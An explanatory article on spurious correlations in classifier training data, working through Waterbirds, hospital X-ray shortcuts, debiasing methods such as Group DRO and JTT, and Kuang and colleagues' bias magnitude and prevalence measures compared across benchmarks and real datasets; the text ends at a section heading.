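# Spurious correlations in real-world data: how they differ from benchmark biases, and why debiasing methods miss them

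## What is a spurious correlation in a dataset, and what is debiasing meant to achieve?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of a disease to an X-ray image. Developers usually train it on inputs whose labels they already know, using an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels. The classifier can come to rely on anything that helps predict the label, including things that only happen to accompany it. If most training photographs of sport climbing show a rock wall, the classifier may depend on the wall and miss people who climb indoors or on ice.

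A *spurious correlation* is a link between two things that go together in the training data but not where the model is later used, because no causal relationship connects them (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, *Rethinking Debiasing*, 2024; preprint, fourth version May 2025). Researchers also call this a dataset bias. They use "bias" in the statistical sense, so it can concern forests and lakes as well as race or gender. *Debiasing* means training a model on biased data in ways meant to keep it from depending on the correlation.

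### The Waterbirds example

Much of the research on debiasing uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forest. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or a landbird (every other species). In the training set, Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

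The kind of bird is the *target attribute*, the property that the model should predict. The background is the *spurious attribute*, a different property that correlates with the target. A *feature* is one value of an attribute, so "water" and "land" are the two features of the background. All images that share one combination of bird and background form a *group*, which gives Waterbirds four groups. Images whose background matches the bird are *bias-aligned*, and those whose background does not match are *bias-conflicting*. (Datasets in which some samples carry no biased feature at all also need the term *bias-neutral*; Waterbirds has no such samples.)

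Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images, with only 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper that proposes a way to find groups automatically, lists all four counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. In total, 4,555 images are bias-aligned and 240 are bias-conflicting.

A rule could ignore the bird and use only the background, labeling every image with water "waterbird" and every image with land "landbird". It would label all 4,555 aligned images correctly, which is 95.0% of the training set, and the other 240 incorrectly.

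Ordinary training gives a model little reason to avoid this rule. The standard procedure is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which searches for the model parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss ℓ is a number that grows with the model's error on one example, an image x with label y:

> ERM: minimise over θ the average of ℓ(θ; x, y) over all training examples.

Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. A model could misclassify all of them and lose about one percentage point of training accuracy.

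Real networks do better than the background rule. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and measured its accuracy on new images from each group. The last column below shows their results, next to those of the background rule on the training set.

| Group | Training images | Share | Background rule (training set) | ERM network (test set) |
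|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96.3% |
| All images | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% | 97.3% |

The network must have learned something about birds, or it would have failed completely on the two middle rows. It has also learned to use the background, since its error rate on the same kind of bird, landbirds, rises from 0.7% on land backgrounds to 26.7% on water backgrounds.

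### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

The 97.3% in the bottom row is *average accuracy*, which depends on how common each group is. In Sagawa and colleagues' test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. But they weight each group by its share of the skewed training set when they compute the average, so the first row counts for nearly three quarters of it. If all four groups counted equally, the same network would score 85.4%.

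*Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, removes this dependence. Here it is 72.6%. Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. A model with high worst-group accuracy will therefore stay accurate even if most of the birds it sees in deployment are waterbirds on land, but this guarantee covers only the groups that someone has defined.

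A difference of two or three points between methods from different papers means little, because published results vary more than that even for the same method and dataset. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% under standard settings, Liu and colleagues report 72.6%, and *ExMap* reports 76.8%. Much of this spread probably comes from how each team tuned the training. Waterbirds also contains some mislabelled images, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out.

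### The same failure in hospitals

Waterbirds is made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, but the same failure occurs in data collected for practical use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital was correlated with the label, as the background is in Waterbirds. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of test images from these two institutions, with help from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image.

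The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new images from the two institutions that supplied its training data, and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

That drop could have other causes, and the Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases. A controlled experiment by Zech and colleagues is better evidence. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two institutions. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The internal test overstated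 the network's performance elsewhere by more when the hospital was a better predictor of the disease.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in COVID-19 detectors, which had high accuracy on images from sources that had supplied training images but poor accuracy on images from other sources. They attributed this to cues such as differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning.

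An ordinary test set would not have exposed either problem, because developers usually test on a held-out part of the collected data, which contains the same spurious correlation as the rest. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as a common reason why average accuracy overestimates how well a model will generalise.

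### Debiasing with bias labels

A debiasing method has to raise worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy too much, while training on biased data. This is easiest when every training sample has a *bias label*, an annotation of its spurious attribute. The bias label and the class label together determine the sample's group, so many papers refer to group labels instead.

The usual reference method with labels is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it. It replaces the average over all examples with the average in the worst group:

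Group DRO computes the average loss ℓ(θ; x, y) over the training examples in each group g and chooses the model parameters θ that make the largest of these averages as small as possible.

Under this objective, the 56 waterbirds on land matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land whenever the waterbirds' group has the highest loss. The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it takes examples from a group, raises that group's weight according to the loss on those examples, rescales all the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to that group's weight. Groups with a high loss gain influence over the updates until the model improves on them.

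Group DRO works less well with large neural networks because they can memorise their training set. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so the algorithm has almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. Under standard settings, Group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds only from 60.0% to 76.9%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where the target is hair colour and the spurious attribute is gender, it brought no gain, with both methods scoring 41.1%.

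Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong regularisation, meaning constraints that stop a network from fitting the training data perfectly. Regularisation alone reduced accuracy on the small groups, because the network could no longer memorise every example. ERM fell to 21.3% on the worst Waterbirds group, while Group DRO reached 84.6% under the same constraint. After a wider search over settings, Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (91.4% against 63.7%) but lower average accuracy (93.5% against 97.0%).

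Much of that gain seems to come just from having group labels. When the same team sampled all groups equally often during training, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group reached 88.0%. But equal sampling did not help on MultiNLI, a language task in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. There, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, slightly below ERM at 66.4%, and 77.7% with Group DRO.

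### Debiasing without bias labels

The backgrounds in Waterbirds required no extra labeling because the dataset's creators chose them, but in other datasets someone has to produce the labels. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier for toxic online comments, which can learn to associate mentions of certain religions or ethnic groups with toxicity. To label that bias, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

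Annotators can only label a bias that somebody has noticed, and this is a bigger obstacle than the cost of labelling. Zech and colleagues found that, within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers discovered this only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand, so nobody could have asked for a "scanner" label before then.

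A second family of methods therefore tries to do without bias labels. Just Train Twice (JTT), Liu and colleagues' method, trains a model briefly with ERM, collects the training examples it gets wrong, which should be mostly bias-conflicting, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, closing three quarters of the gap to Group DRO's 91.4%.

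Methods that train without bias labels may still need them to choose settings. Developers choose settings such as the length of training by checking candidate models on a separate validation set, and JTT needs bias labels for that set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's accuracy in the worst group fell to 62.5%, and that of an earlier method, Learning from Failure, fell from 78.0% to 44.1%. JTT still reached 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images, but someone must already know the bias to label 119 images, just as they must to label 4,795. More recent papers, among them *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), therefore distinguish between methods that use group labels in training, only for validation, or not at all.

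Even the strictest of these settings looks close to solved on Waterbirds. *ExMap* reports 92.5% accuracy in the worst group without using any group labels. It clusters heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the model, then treats the clusters as groups. It is less clear whether such results hold on other datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods across several test datasets and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

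Waterbirds has a very strong bias that its makers deliberately built into every image. Kuang and colleagues ask whether such benchmarks represent the biases in real-world data, and whether methods that succeed on the benchmarks can also handle those real biases.

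## How can the bias in a dataset be measured feature by feature?

Kuang and colleagues propose two measures for comparing the bias in Waterbirds with the bias in real-world data. The first is how strongly a single feature shifts the probabilities of the labels, and the second is how many samples carry a feature that shifts them strongly. The 95% that Sagawa and colleagues used to build Waterbirds can't be used for this comparison, because it describes how they placed birds on backgrounds, and most datasets have no designer who chose such a percentage.

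### Describing a dataset by its attributes

Their work starts from a framework by Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, who describe each image by a list of attributes, each with a finite set of values. One attribute is the label. The others are nuisance attributes, such as the hospital that took a mammogram. The probability of an image x together with its attributes y¹, …, yᴷ then splits into two factors:

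> p(x, y¹, …, yᴷ) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) × p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

The first factor is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second is what images with that combination look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that only the first factor changes between training and use. In Waterbirds, a gull over the sea would then look the same in both, but the mix of birds and backgrounds could differ. Under that assumption, a table of how often each combination occurs is enough to describe the bias.

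For a label y and one nuisance attribute s, the frequency of each label is the sum of P(y | s) × P(s) over all values of s. Wiles and colleagues use these two terms to separate three kinds of shift:

- In a spurious correlation, P(y | s) in the training data differs from P(y | s) in use.
- In low-data drift, some values of s are much rarer in training than in use, so P(s) differs.
- In unseen data shift, some values of s never occur in training at all, which is the extreme case of a difference in P(s).

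*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), which reuses the three shifts, illustrates a spurious correlation with a training set of only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. A model could name every shape from its colour alone.

Here the correlation is between two attributes, colour and shape. Kuang and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately for each feature, such as a single colour, because one colour might predict a shape well while another predicts nothing.

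### Three earlier measures

Kuang and colleagues sort the measures in earlier papers into three types. In the table below, y is the target attribute, t is one of its classes, s is the spurious attribute, and a is one of its features. The last column shows each measure applied to the Waterbirds training set.

| Measure | Formula | Sign of a strong correlation | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature given class | P(s = a \| y = t) | High value | Water given waterbird: 95.0%; land given landbird: 95.0% |
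| Class given feature | P(y = t \| s = a) | High value | Waterbird given water: 85.2%; landbird given land: 98.4% |
| Conditional entropy | H(y \| s) | Value near 0 | 0.17 nats |

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label with probabilities P(y), it is

> H(y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

which is 0 when one label is certain and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two labels are equally likely. With the natural logarithm the unit is the *nat*. The conditional entropy H(y | s) is the entropy of the label among the samples with each feature, averaged over the features in proportion to their frequency. Kuang and colleagues trace this measure to the paper that introduced Learning from Failure.

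The first two rows of the table give different results for Waterbirds. The probability of the feature given the class is the same for both kinds of bird. But landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so even the 5% of landbirds on water make up a noticeable share of the water images. A land background is therefore a more reliable sign of a landbird than a water background is of a waterbird. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the same class probabilities for each background as the table.

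### Four requirements for a better measure

Kuang and colleagues set four requirements for a measure of spurious correlation. For each requirement, they use an invented dataset to show how an earlier measure can mislead.

**Bias can be measured separately for each feature.** In a made-up example, a model has to tell men from women in 10,000 photographs, half of them of men. A skateboard appears in 200 photographs, 196 of men and 4 of women. (Kuang and colleagues mention a link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, but these counts are invented.) Guessing "man" whenever a skateboard appears is right 98% of the time. Yet the conditional entropy of the label, given whether a skateboard appears, is 0.681, barely below the 0.693 of a dataset with no correlation, because the other 9,800 photographs dominate the average.

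Probabilities for individual features avoid this averaging. But according to Kuang and colleagues, earlier researchers who used such probabilities assumed that every feature of an attribute was about equally predictive, so they in effect treated each probability as a measure of the whole attribute.

A measure of bias should condition on the spurious attribute, because the model has to infer the class from an image that contains traces of that attribute. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a portable scanner took the images of 95 of them and of 4,950 of the 9,900 healthy patients. Among the 5,045 patients with portable images, only 1.9% are ill, compared with 1% overall. Conditioning on the class instead gives 95%, which makes the bias look severe. Kuang and colleagues add that the spurious attribute is usually easier to learn than the target, so a model can already use it while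 it is learning to predict the label.

**A measure of bias needs to account for the overall distribution of labels.** Suppose 900 of 1,000 bird photographs show landbirds and 900 have a land background, with no connection between the two. Then 810 photographs show landbirds on land, 90 show landbirds on water, 90 show waterbirds on land and 10 show waterbirds on water. The probability of a landbird given land is 90%, and so is the probability of land given a landbird. Both are high, but the probability of a landbird given water is also 90%, so the background doesn't help predict the type of bird.

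Conditional entropy has the same weakness. Here it is 0.325, less than half of the 0.693 for two equally likely classes, only because landbirds are so common. Kuang and colleagues treat the measure as the difference in entropy with and without the spurious attribute, which would correct for this, but their formula contains no subtraction.

A measure of a feature's bias should compare the full distribution of labels among examples with the feature to the distribution in the whole dataset, rather than compare only how uncertain the label is in each. Suppose 80% of the birds in a collection are landbirds, but 80% of those photographed with a boat are waterbirds. The entropy of the label is 0.50 nats in both cases, because an 80/20 split is equally uncertain whichever class is larger. A measure based on the change in entropy would therefore give the boat a value of zero, even though the boat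 changes the best guess from landbird to waterbird.

### Bias magnitude

To meet all four requirements, Kuang and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The *bias magnitude* of a feature a is the divergence between the distribution of labels in the whole dataset and the distribution among samples with that feature:

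> magnitude(a) = KL(P(y), P(y | s = a)) = Σ P(y) ln [ P(y) / P(y | s = a) ]

The sum runs over all classes. It is zero when the feature does not change the probability of any class, and positive otherwise. Its values in the four invented datasets are as follows.

| Feature | Value of the misleading measure | Bias magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Skateboard | Conditional entropy 0.681 (no correlation: 0.693) | 1.27 |
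| Portable scanner | Feature given class 95% | 0.003 |
| Land background, unconnected to the birds | Class given feature 90% | 0 |
| Boat | Change in entropy 0 | 0.83 |

### Bias prevalence and bias-neutral samples

A large magnitude is not enough to show that a dataset as a whole is heavily biased, since the feature may be rare, like the skateboard. Kuang and colleagues therefore choose a threshold θ, call a feature biased if its magnitude exceeds θ, and add up how often the biased features occur. The result is the *bias prevalence*:

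> prevalence = Σ P(s = a), summed over all features a with magnitude(a) > θ

With a threshold of 0.1, the skateboard is a biased feature but its absence is not. Men make up 49% of the photographs without a skateboard instead of 50%, so the magnitude for that feature is only 0.0002. The prevalence is therefore 200 out of 10,000 photographs, or 2%.

The other 98% of the photographs are neither bias-aligned nor bias-conflicting, because both terms presuppose a biased feature and a photograph without a skateboard has none. Kuang and colleagues call such samples *bias-neutral*. If g(a) is the class that goes with a biased feature a, the three categories are:

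- bias-aligned: the sample's feature is biased, and its label is g(a);
- bias-conflicting: the sample's feature is biased, and its label is some other class;
- bias-neutral: the sample's feature is not biased.

The invented collection has 196 aligned photographs (men with skateboards), 4 conflicting ones (women with skateboards) and 9,800 neutral ones. Prevalence is the share of samples that are either aligned or conflicting, so the neutral share is one minus the prevalence. The older division into aligned and conflicting samples covers every sample only if the prevalence is 1.

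The class g(a) is easy to find when there are two classes, because a biased feature makes one more likely and the other less likely. With ten classes, a feature might make one class much rarer and the other nine slightly more common. The magnitude of its bias could then be large even though the feature doesn't align with any single class.

### Waterbirds, step by step

The calculation for Waterbirds needs only the four group counts, which give the distribution of labels in the whole training set and on each background.

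| Images | Number | Share of waterbirds | Share of landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,795 | 1,113 / 4,795 = 0.2321 | 3,682 / 4,795 = 0.7679 |
| Water background | 1,241 | 1,057 / 1,241 = 0.8517 | 184 / 1,241 = 0.1483 |
| Land background | 3,554 | 56 / 3,554 = 0.0158 | 3,498 / 3,554 = 0.9842 |

Each magnitude compares the first row with one of the other two:

> magnitude(water) = 0.2321 × ln(0.2321 / 0.8517) + 0.7679 × ln(0.7679 / 0.1483) = −0.302 + 1.263 ≈ 0.96
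>
> magnitude(land) = 0.2321 × ln(0.2321 / 0.0158) + 0.7679 × ln(0.7679 / 0.9842) = 0.624 − 0.191 ≈ 0.43

Both values exceed 0.1, so both backgrounds are biased features at that threshold. Water appears in 25.9% of the images and land in the other 74.1%, so no image is neutral and the prevalence is 1.

Water has more than twice the magnitude of land, even though land is the more reliable clue. Landbirds already make up 77% of the dataset, and a land background only raises their share to 98%. A water background raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 85%, which reverses the best guess, as the boat did. A measure based on entropy would rank land above water, because the entropy of the label falls from 0.54 in the whole dataset to 0.08 on land, but only to 0.42 on water.

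### Comparison with mutual information

*Mutual information* is a more common way to measure the link between two attributes. It is the amount by which knowing one attribute reduces the entropy of the other:

> I(y; s) = H(y) − H(y | s)

For Waterbirds, the mutual information is 0.54 − 0.17 = 0.37 nats. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report the same value in *Change is Hard*, which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets. They also divide the mutual information by the average of the two attributes' entropies, so that 1 means a perfect correlation and datasets with different label distributions are easier to compare. Waterbirds scores 0.67 on this scale, far more than any other dataset they measured.

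Mutual information is closely related to bias magnitude. It equals the average, over all features, of a KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order:

> I(y; s) = Σ P(s = a) × KL(P(y | s = a), P(y))

The reversed divergence is 0.86 for water and 0.20 for land. Their average, weighted by how often each background occurs, is again 0.37. Mutual information therefore accounts for the label distribution and compares whole distributions, as Kuang and colleagues require, but it combines each feature's strength and frequency into a single number.

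Very different datasets can have the same mutual information. In the skateboard collection, it is 0.012. It would also be 0.012 if half of the photographs were taken indoors and half outdoors, with men in just under 58% of the indoor photographs and just over 42% of the outdoor ones. The skateboard is a nearly decisive clue in 2% of the images, while the setting is a weak clue in every image. Magnitude and prevalence show this difference. The skateboard has a magnitude of 1.27 and a prevalence of 2%, whereas indoor and outdoor settings each have a magnitude of about 0.012, so their prevalence is zero at a threshold of 0.1.

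Yang and colleagues build on Wiles and colleagues' framework too, but use it to analyse how a spurious feature affects a prediction. They divide the contents of an image x into core features, which really do belong to the class, and an attribute a, such as the background. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability of a class as a product of three terms:

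> P(y | x) = [ P(core | y) / P(core) ] × [ P(a | y, core) / P(a | core) ] × P(y)

A spurious correlation affects the middle term. Without the core features, this term equals P(y | a) / P(y), the factor by which the attribute raises or lowers the probability of the class. For waterbirds on water, the factor is 0.852 / 0.232, or about 3.7. Bias magnitude is calculated from the negative logarithms of these factors, averaged over the classes.

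The last term, P(y), lets Yang and colleagues treat unequal classes separately from spurious correlation. They list both problems for Waterbirds, along with unequal background frequencies. A model might therefore do badly on waterbirds on land partly because its training data contains few waterbirds overall.

### Rare exceptions can dominate the magnitude

The order of the two distributions matters because the KL divergence isn't symmetric. Kuang and colleagues put the overall distribution first, so the denominator is the probability of each class given the feature. If a feature never occurs with some class, that probability is zero and the magnitude is infinite.

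Waterbirds shows how sensitive this makes the measure. Removing 55 of the 56 waterbirds on land, about 1% of the training set, would raise the magnitude of land from 0.43 to 1.29, and removing the last one would make it infinite. With the distributions in the opposite order, removing all 56 would only raise the value from 0.20 to 0.25. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* points out that some debiasing papers use training sets without any conflicting samples. In those sets, every biased feature has infinite magnitude.

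Rare features can also get an infinite magnitude by chance. If a feature occurs in only three images of a dataset with two equally common classes, all three have a one in four chance of belonging to the same class. One such feature adds almost nothing to the prevalence, but thousands of rare words in a collection of texts could add up. A researcher could avoid the infinities by adding a small constant to every count, although the magnitudes of rare features would then depend on the constant.

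For their mathematical proofs, Kuang and colleagues use a simpler measure that is always finite. They subtract the overall probability of the associated class from its probability given the feature, then divide by the largest possible difference. Water raises the probability of a waterbird by 0.62 out of a possible 0.77, or 81%. Land raises the probability of a landbird by 0.22 out of a possible 0.23, or 93%. They consider the simpler measure consistent with the original because it meets the same four requirements. But on Waterbirds, land is the more biased feature by the simpler measure, while water is more biased by the KL divergence.

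### The threshold decides which samples are neutral

The prevalence of Waterbirds is 1 for any threshold below 0.43. Between 0.43 and 0.96, only water counts as biased, so the prevalence drops to 0.26. Above 0.96, it is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, all 3,554 images with a land background would be neutral, including the 56 waterbirds on land, the group on which Liu and colleagues' ordinary network was least accurate. "Neutral" therefore means only that a feature's magnitude is below the chosen threshold, and a model may still rely on that feature.

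Kuang and colleagues compare datasets over a range of thresholds, which makes their conclusions less dependent on any one choice. But the threshold still matters for a distribution that they designed to have low magnitude and low prevalence. It has ten classes and ten features, and each feature raises the probability of its own class from 10% to 50%. By their formula, every feature has a magnitude of 0.37. The prevalence is therefore 1 at a threshold of 0.1 and zero at a threshold of 0.4, so the threshold alone determines whether the prevalence is low. They acknowledge that the choice of threshold is not intuitive for this distribution. When they sort its samples into categories, they set the threshold to zero, so that every sample is either aligned or conflicting.

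### What a table of counts leaves out

Both numbers require bias labels, so researchers can't calculate them for a bias nobody has noticed, such as the one from the scanners at Mount Sinai. Even for a known attribute, researchers have to decide what counts as one feature. The water backgrounds in Waterbirds include oceans and lakes. If gulls were mostly over the ocean and stray landbirds mostly over lakes, measuring oceans and lakes separately would give different magnitudes than measuring "water" as one feature.

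Both numbers also cover only one attribute at a time. Two attributes might each be unrelated to the label but together predict it perfectly. If every man in a dataset either wore a hat indoors or went bareheaded outdoors, and every woman either wore a hat outdoors or went bareheaded indoors, then "hat" and "indoors" could both have a magnitude of zero.

Bias magnitude also can't distinguish a spurious feature from a genuine one. If annotators labelled webbed feet in Waterbirds, the feature would probably have a large magnitude, since webbed feet are a good reason to call a bird a waterbird. The formula uses only the training data, but whether a correlation is spurious depends on its cause and on whether it holds where the model is used. Yang and colleagues' definition covers part of this by requiring that the attribute no longer depend on the label in the test data once the core features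 are known. With bias magnitude, a person has to judge which features are spurious before choosing what to measure.

The counts also don't measure whether a model can learn the feature. Bell and colleagues argue that the effect of a spurious correlation depends on how strongly the attribute and the target are associated, how easily a model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the target. They criticise mutual information for covering only the first of these, and bias magnitude has the same limitation. Their example is a model that has to recognise coloured digits but processes images only in greyscale. Even if colour predicts the digit almost perfectly in the training data, this model can't use it.

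Yang and colleagues have the same reservation about their own measures, though they expect models to recognise most of the attributes in their datasets easily, such as backgrounds in pictures or words in text. That seems reasonable for Waterbirds, but not for every dataset. Bell and colleagues built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe in which the continent was very hard to recognise. A simple classifier, using features that a pretrained network extracted from the images, could tell animals from plants well but did no better than chance at naming the continent. In another test, they added noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds. This reduced the correlation's effect on trained models, as measured by a statistic of their own, even though noise in the pixels doesn't change the group counts, and so doesn't change either magnitude.

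## Do the standard test datasets look like data collected from the world?

Kuang and colleagues used their two measures to compare debiasing benchmarks with datasets that nobody had deliberately biased. They concluded that real-world bias is usually much weaker and affects far fewer samples. Their comparison covers only a few datasets, and for most of them it uses one chosen pair of attributes. One of the real-world datasets resembled the benchmarks.

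### How researchers build a biased benchmark

Benchmark makers choose a target attribute and a spurious attribute. For each value of the spurious attribute, they pick one class and make that combination far more common than the others, usually with a probability above 95%. They can create new images or select existing photographs to get this mix. Kuang and colleagues call a dataset of real photographs in a designed mix "semi-synthetic", but earlier papers often called such datasets "real-world".

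Colored MNIST is a simple example. It takes MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and gives each of the ten digits its own colour in 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% of its images, depending on the setting. The table shows the number of images per 1,000 of each digit for three of the digits at the 95% setting, assuming that the exceptions are spread evenly over the other nine colours. The colour names are arbitrary.

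| Digit | Red | Orange | Yellow | Seven other colours together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 38.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 950 | 5.6 | 38.9 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 950 | 38.9 |

Kuang and colleagues call this a *diagonal distribution*, because nearly all the images lie on the diagonal of the table. Each colour predicts a different digit, and all the colours are about equally reliable. If the ten digits are equally common, each colour has a bias magnitude of 2.38 at the 95% setting and 4.44 at the 99.5% setting. The two backgrounds in Waterbirds have magnitudes of 0.96 and 0.43. Every image in Colored MNIST has one of the ten colours, so the prevalence is 1.

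Corrupted CIFAR-10 is built the same way. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the corrupted version ties each kind to its own type of image damage, with the same four percentages. Biased Action Recognition (BAR) uses photographs of people and ties six actions to six kinds of place. In the version that Kuang and colleagues used, 5% of the training images and all of the test images break the pattern, so a model that recognised only the place would get every test image wrong.

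Other benchmarks have looser pairings. Kuang and colleagues used a selection of animal photographs from NICO, with ten animals and ten contexts. Each animal appears in seven contexts during training, some much more often than others. Dogs, for example, appear most often on grass. The test set adds the other three contexts for each animal, so a low score can come from what Wiles and colleagues call unseen data shift as well as from a spurious correlation. Spawrious, a benchmark of generated dog pictures, can tie a group of breeds to a group of backgrounds, so that the background narrows down the breed but doesn't determine it. Every picture's background still makes some breeds more likely than others.

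Researchers can also give natural data this shape by choosing which images to keep. In *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn a series of tasks one after another. They built eight tasks from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and set the correlation so that 95% of the images with a given attribute showed people of one gender. Because the researchers chose the 95% figure, it doesn't measure how often that attribute and gender go together in the original collection.

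### Prevalence in COCO and COMPAS

For comparison, Kuang and colleagues looked at datasets whose mix of attributes came from how people had collected them. In COCO, a collection of internet photographs, they examined gender and skateboards. They also used COMPAS, which contains results from a commercial program of the same name that estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. There they compared each person's race with the risk level the program assigned.

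In the third version of the preprint (March 2025), the prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS, compared with 1 for the benchmarks. The real datasets also had lower prevalence at every other threshold in the comparison.

The invented skateboard collection from the discussion of bias magnitude shows how a table of real data can differ from a diagonal one:

| | Skateboard | No skateboard |
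|---|---|---|
| Man | 196 | 4,804 |
| Woman | 4 | 4,996 |

The first column is extremely lopsided, but the second, which holds most of the photographs, is almost even. In Colored MNIST, every column would be as lopsided as the first.

A feature can change the odds of a class considerably and still fall below the threshold of 0.1, which Kuang and colleagues consider low. When two classes are equally common, a feature passes 0.1 only if it raises the probability of one from 50% to more than 71%. A feature that raised it to 60% would have a magnitude of 0.02, and the samples with that feature would all count as neutral.

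COMPAS is widely known for its bias against African Americans, who make up far more than 15% of the people in the dataset. Its total prevalence is 0.15, so their category must be below the threshold, and only smaller racial categories can be above it. Suppose the program rated 45% of all defendants as high-risk but 60% of the defendants in one group. That gap of 15 percentage points could matter a great deal to the people in the group, but its magnitude would be only 0.05. The low prevalence of COMPAS shows that race is a much weaker clue to the risk level than colour is to the digit in Colored MNIST, but it doesn't show that the disparity affects few people.

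Kuang and colleagues find it surprising that the biases in real datasets have such low magnitudes, given that models still pick them up.

The evidence is less uniform on magnitude than on prevalence. Kuang and colleagues describe the magnitude of real-world bias as generally low, but say COCO may contain features with relatively high magnitude that appear in few images. COCO is therefore better evidence that strong biases can be rare than that real biases are weak.

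### Other real datasets

Kuang and colleagues examined five more datasets, which are harder to summarise in one number. They compared the shape of each distribution with the benchmarks' diagonal pattern.

| Dataset | Target attribute | Spurious attribute | Resembles the benchmarks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | Income | Race | No |
| German Credit | Creditworthiness | Age | No |
| MultiNLI | How one sentence relates to another | Negation words in the second sentence | No |
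| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of a demographic identity | No |
| CelebA | Heavy makeup | Gender | Yes |

"Real" covers several kinds of data here. An online comment in CivilComments can mention several of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female, so it can belong to several groups at once and doesn't fit a table that gives each sample one cell. In MultiNLI, many contradictory sentence pairs contain negation words such as "not". This correlation is an unplanned result of how people collected the data, not a fact about how English speakers usually contradict each other.

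Datasets such as COMPAS and Adult raise a different problem, because the correlation may still hold where a model is used. Racial differences in income also exist outside the Adult dataset, so a model that used race to predict income might be accurate on new data from the same population and still be unfair. Kuang and colleagues treat fairness as one part of the wider problem of model bias, but their definition of a spurious correlation requires that the correlation be absent from the test distribution. For these two datasets, they measure how strongly race predicts the label, which doesn't show whether the correlation would be absent from other data.

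### CelebA resembles the benchmarks

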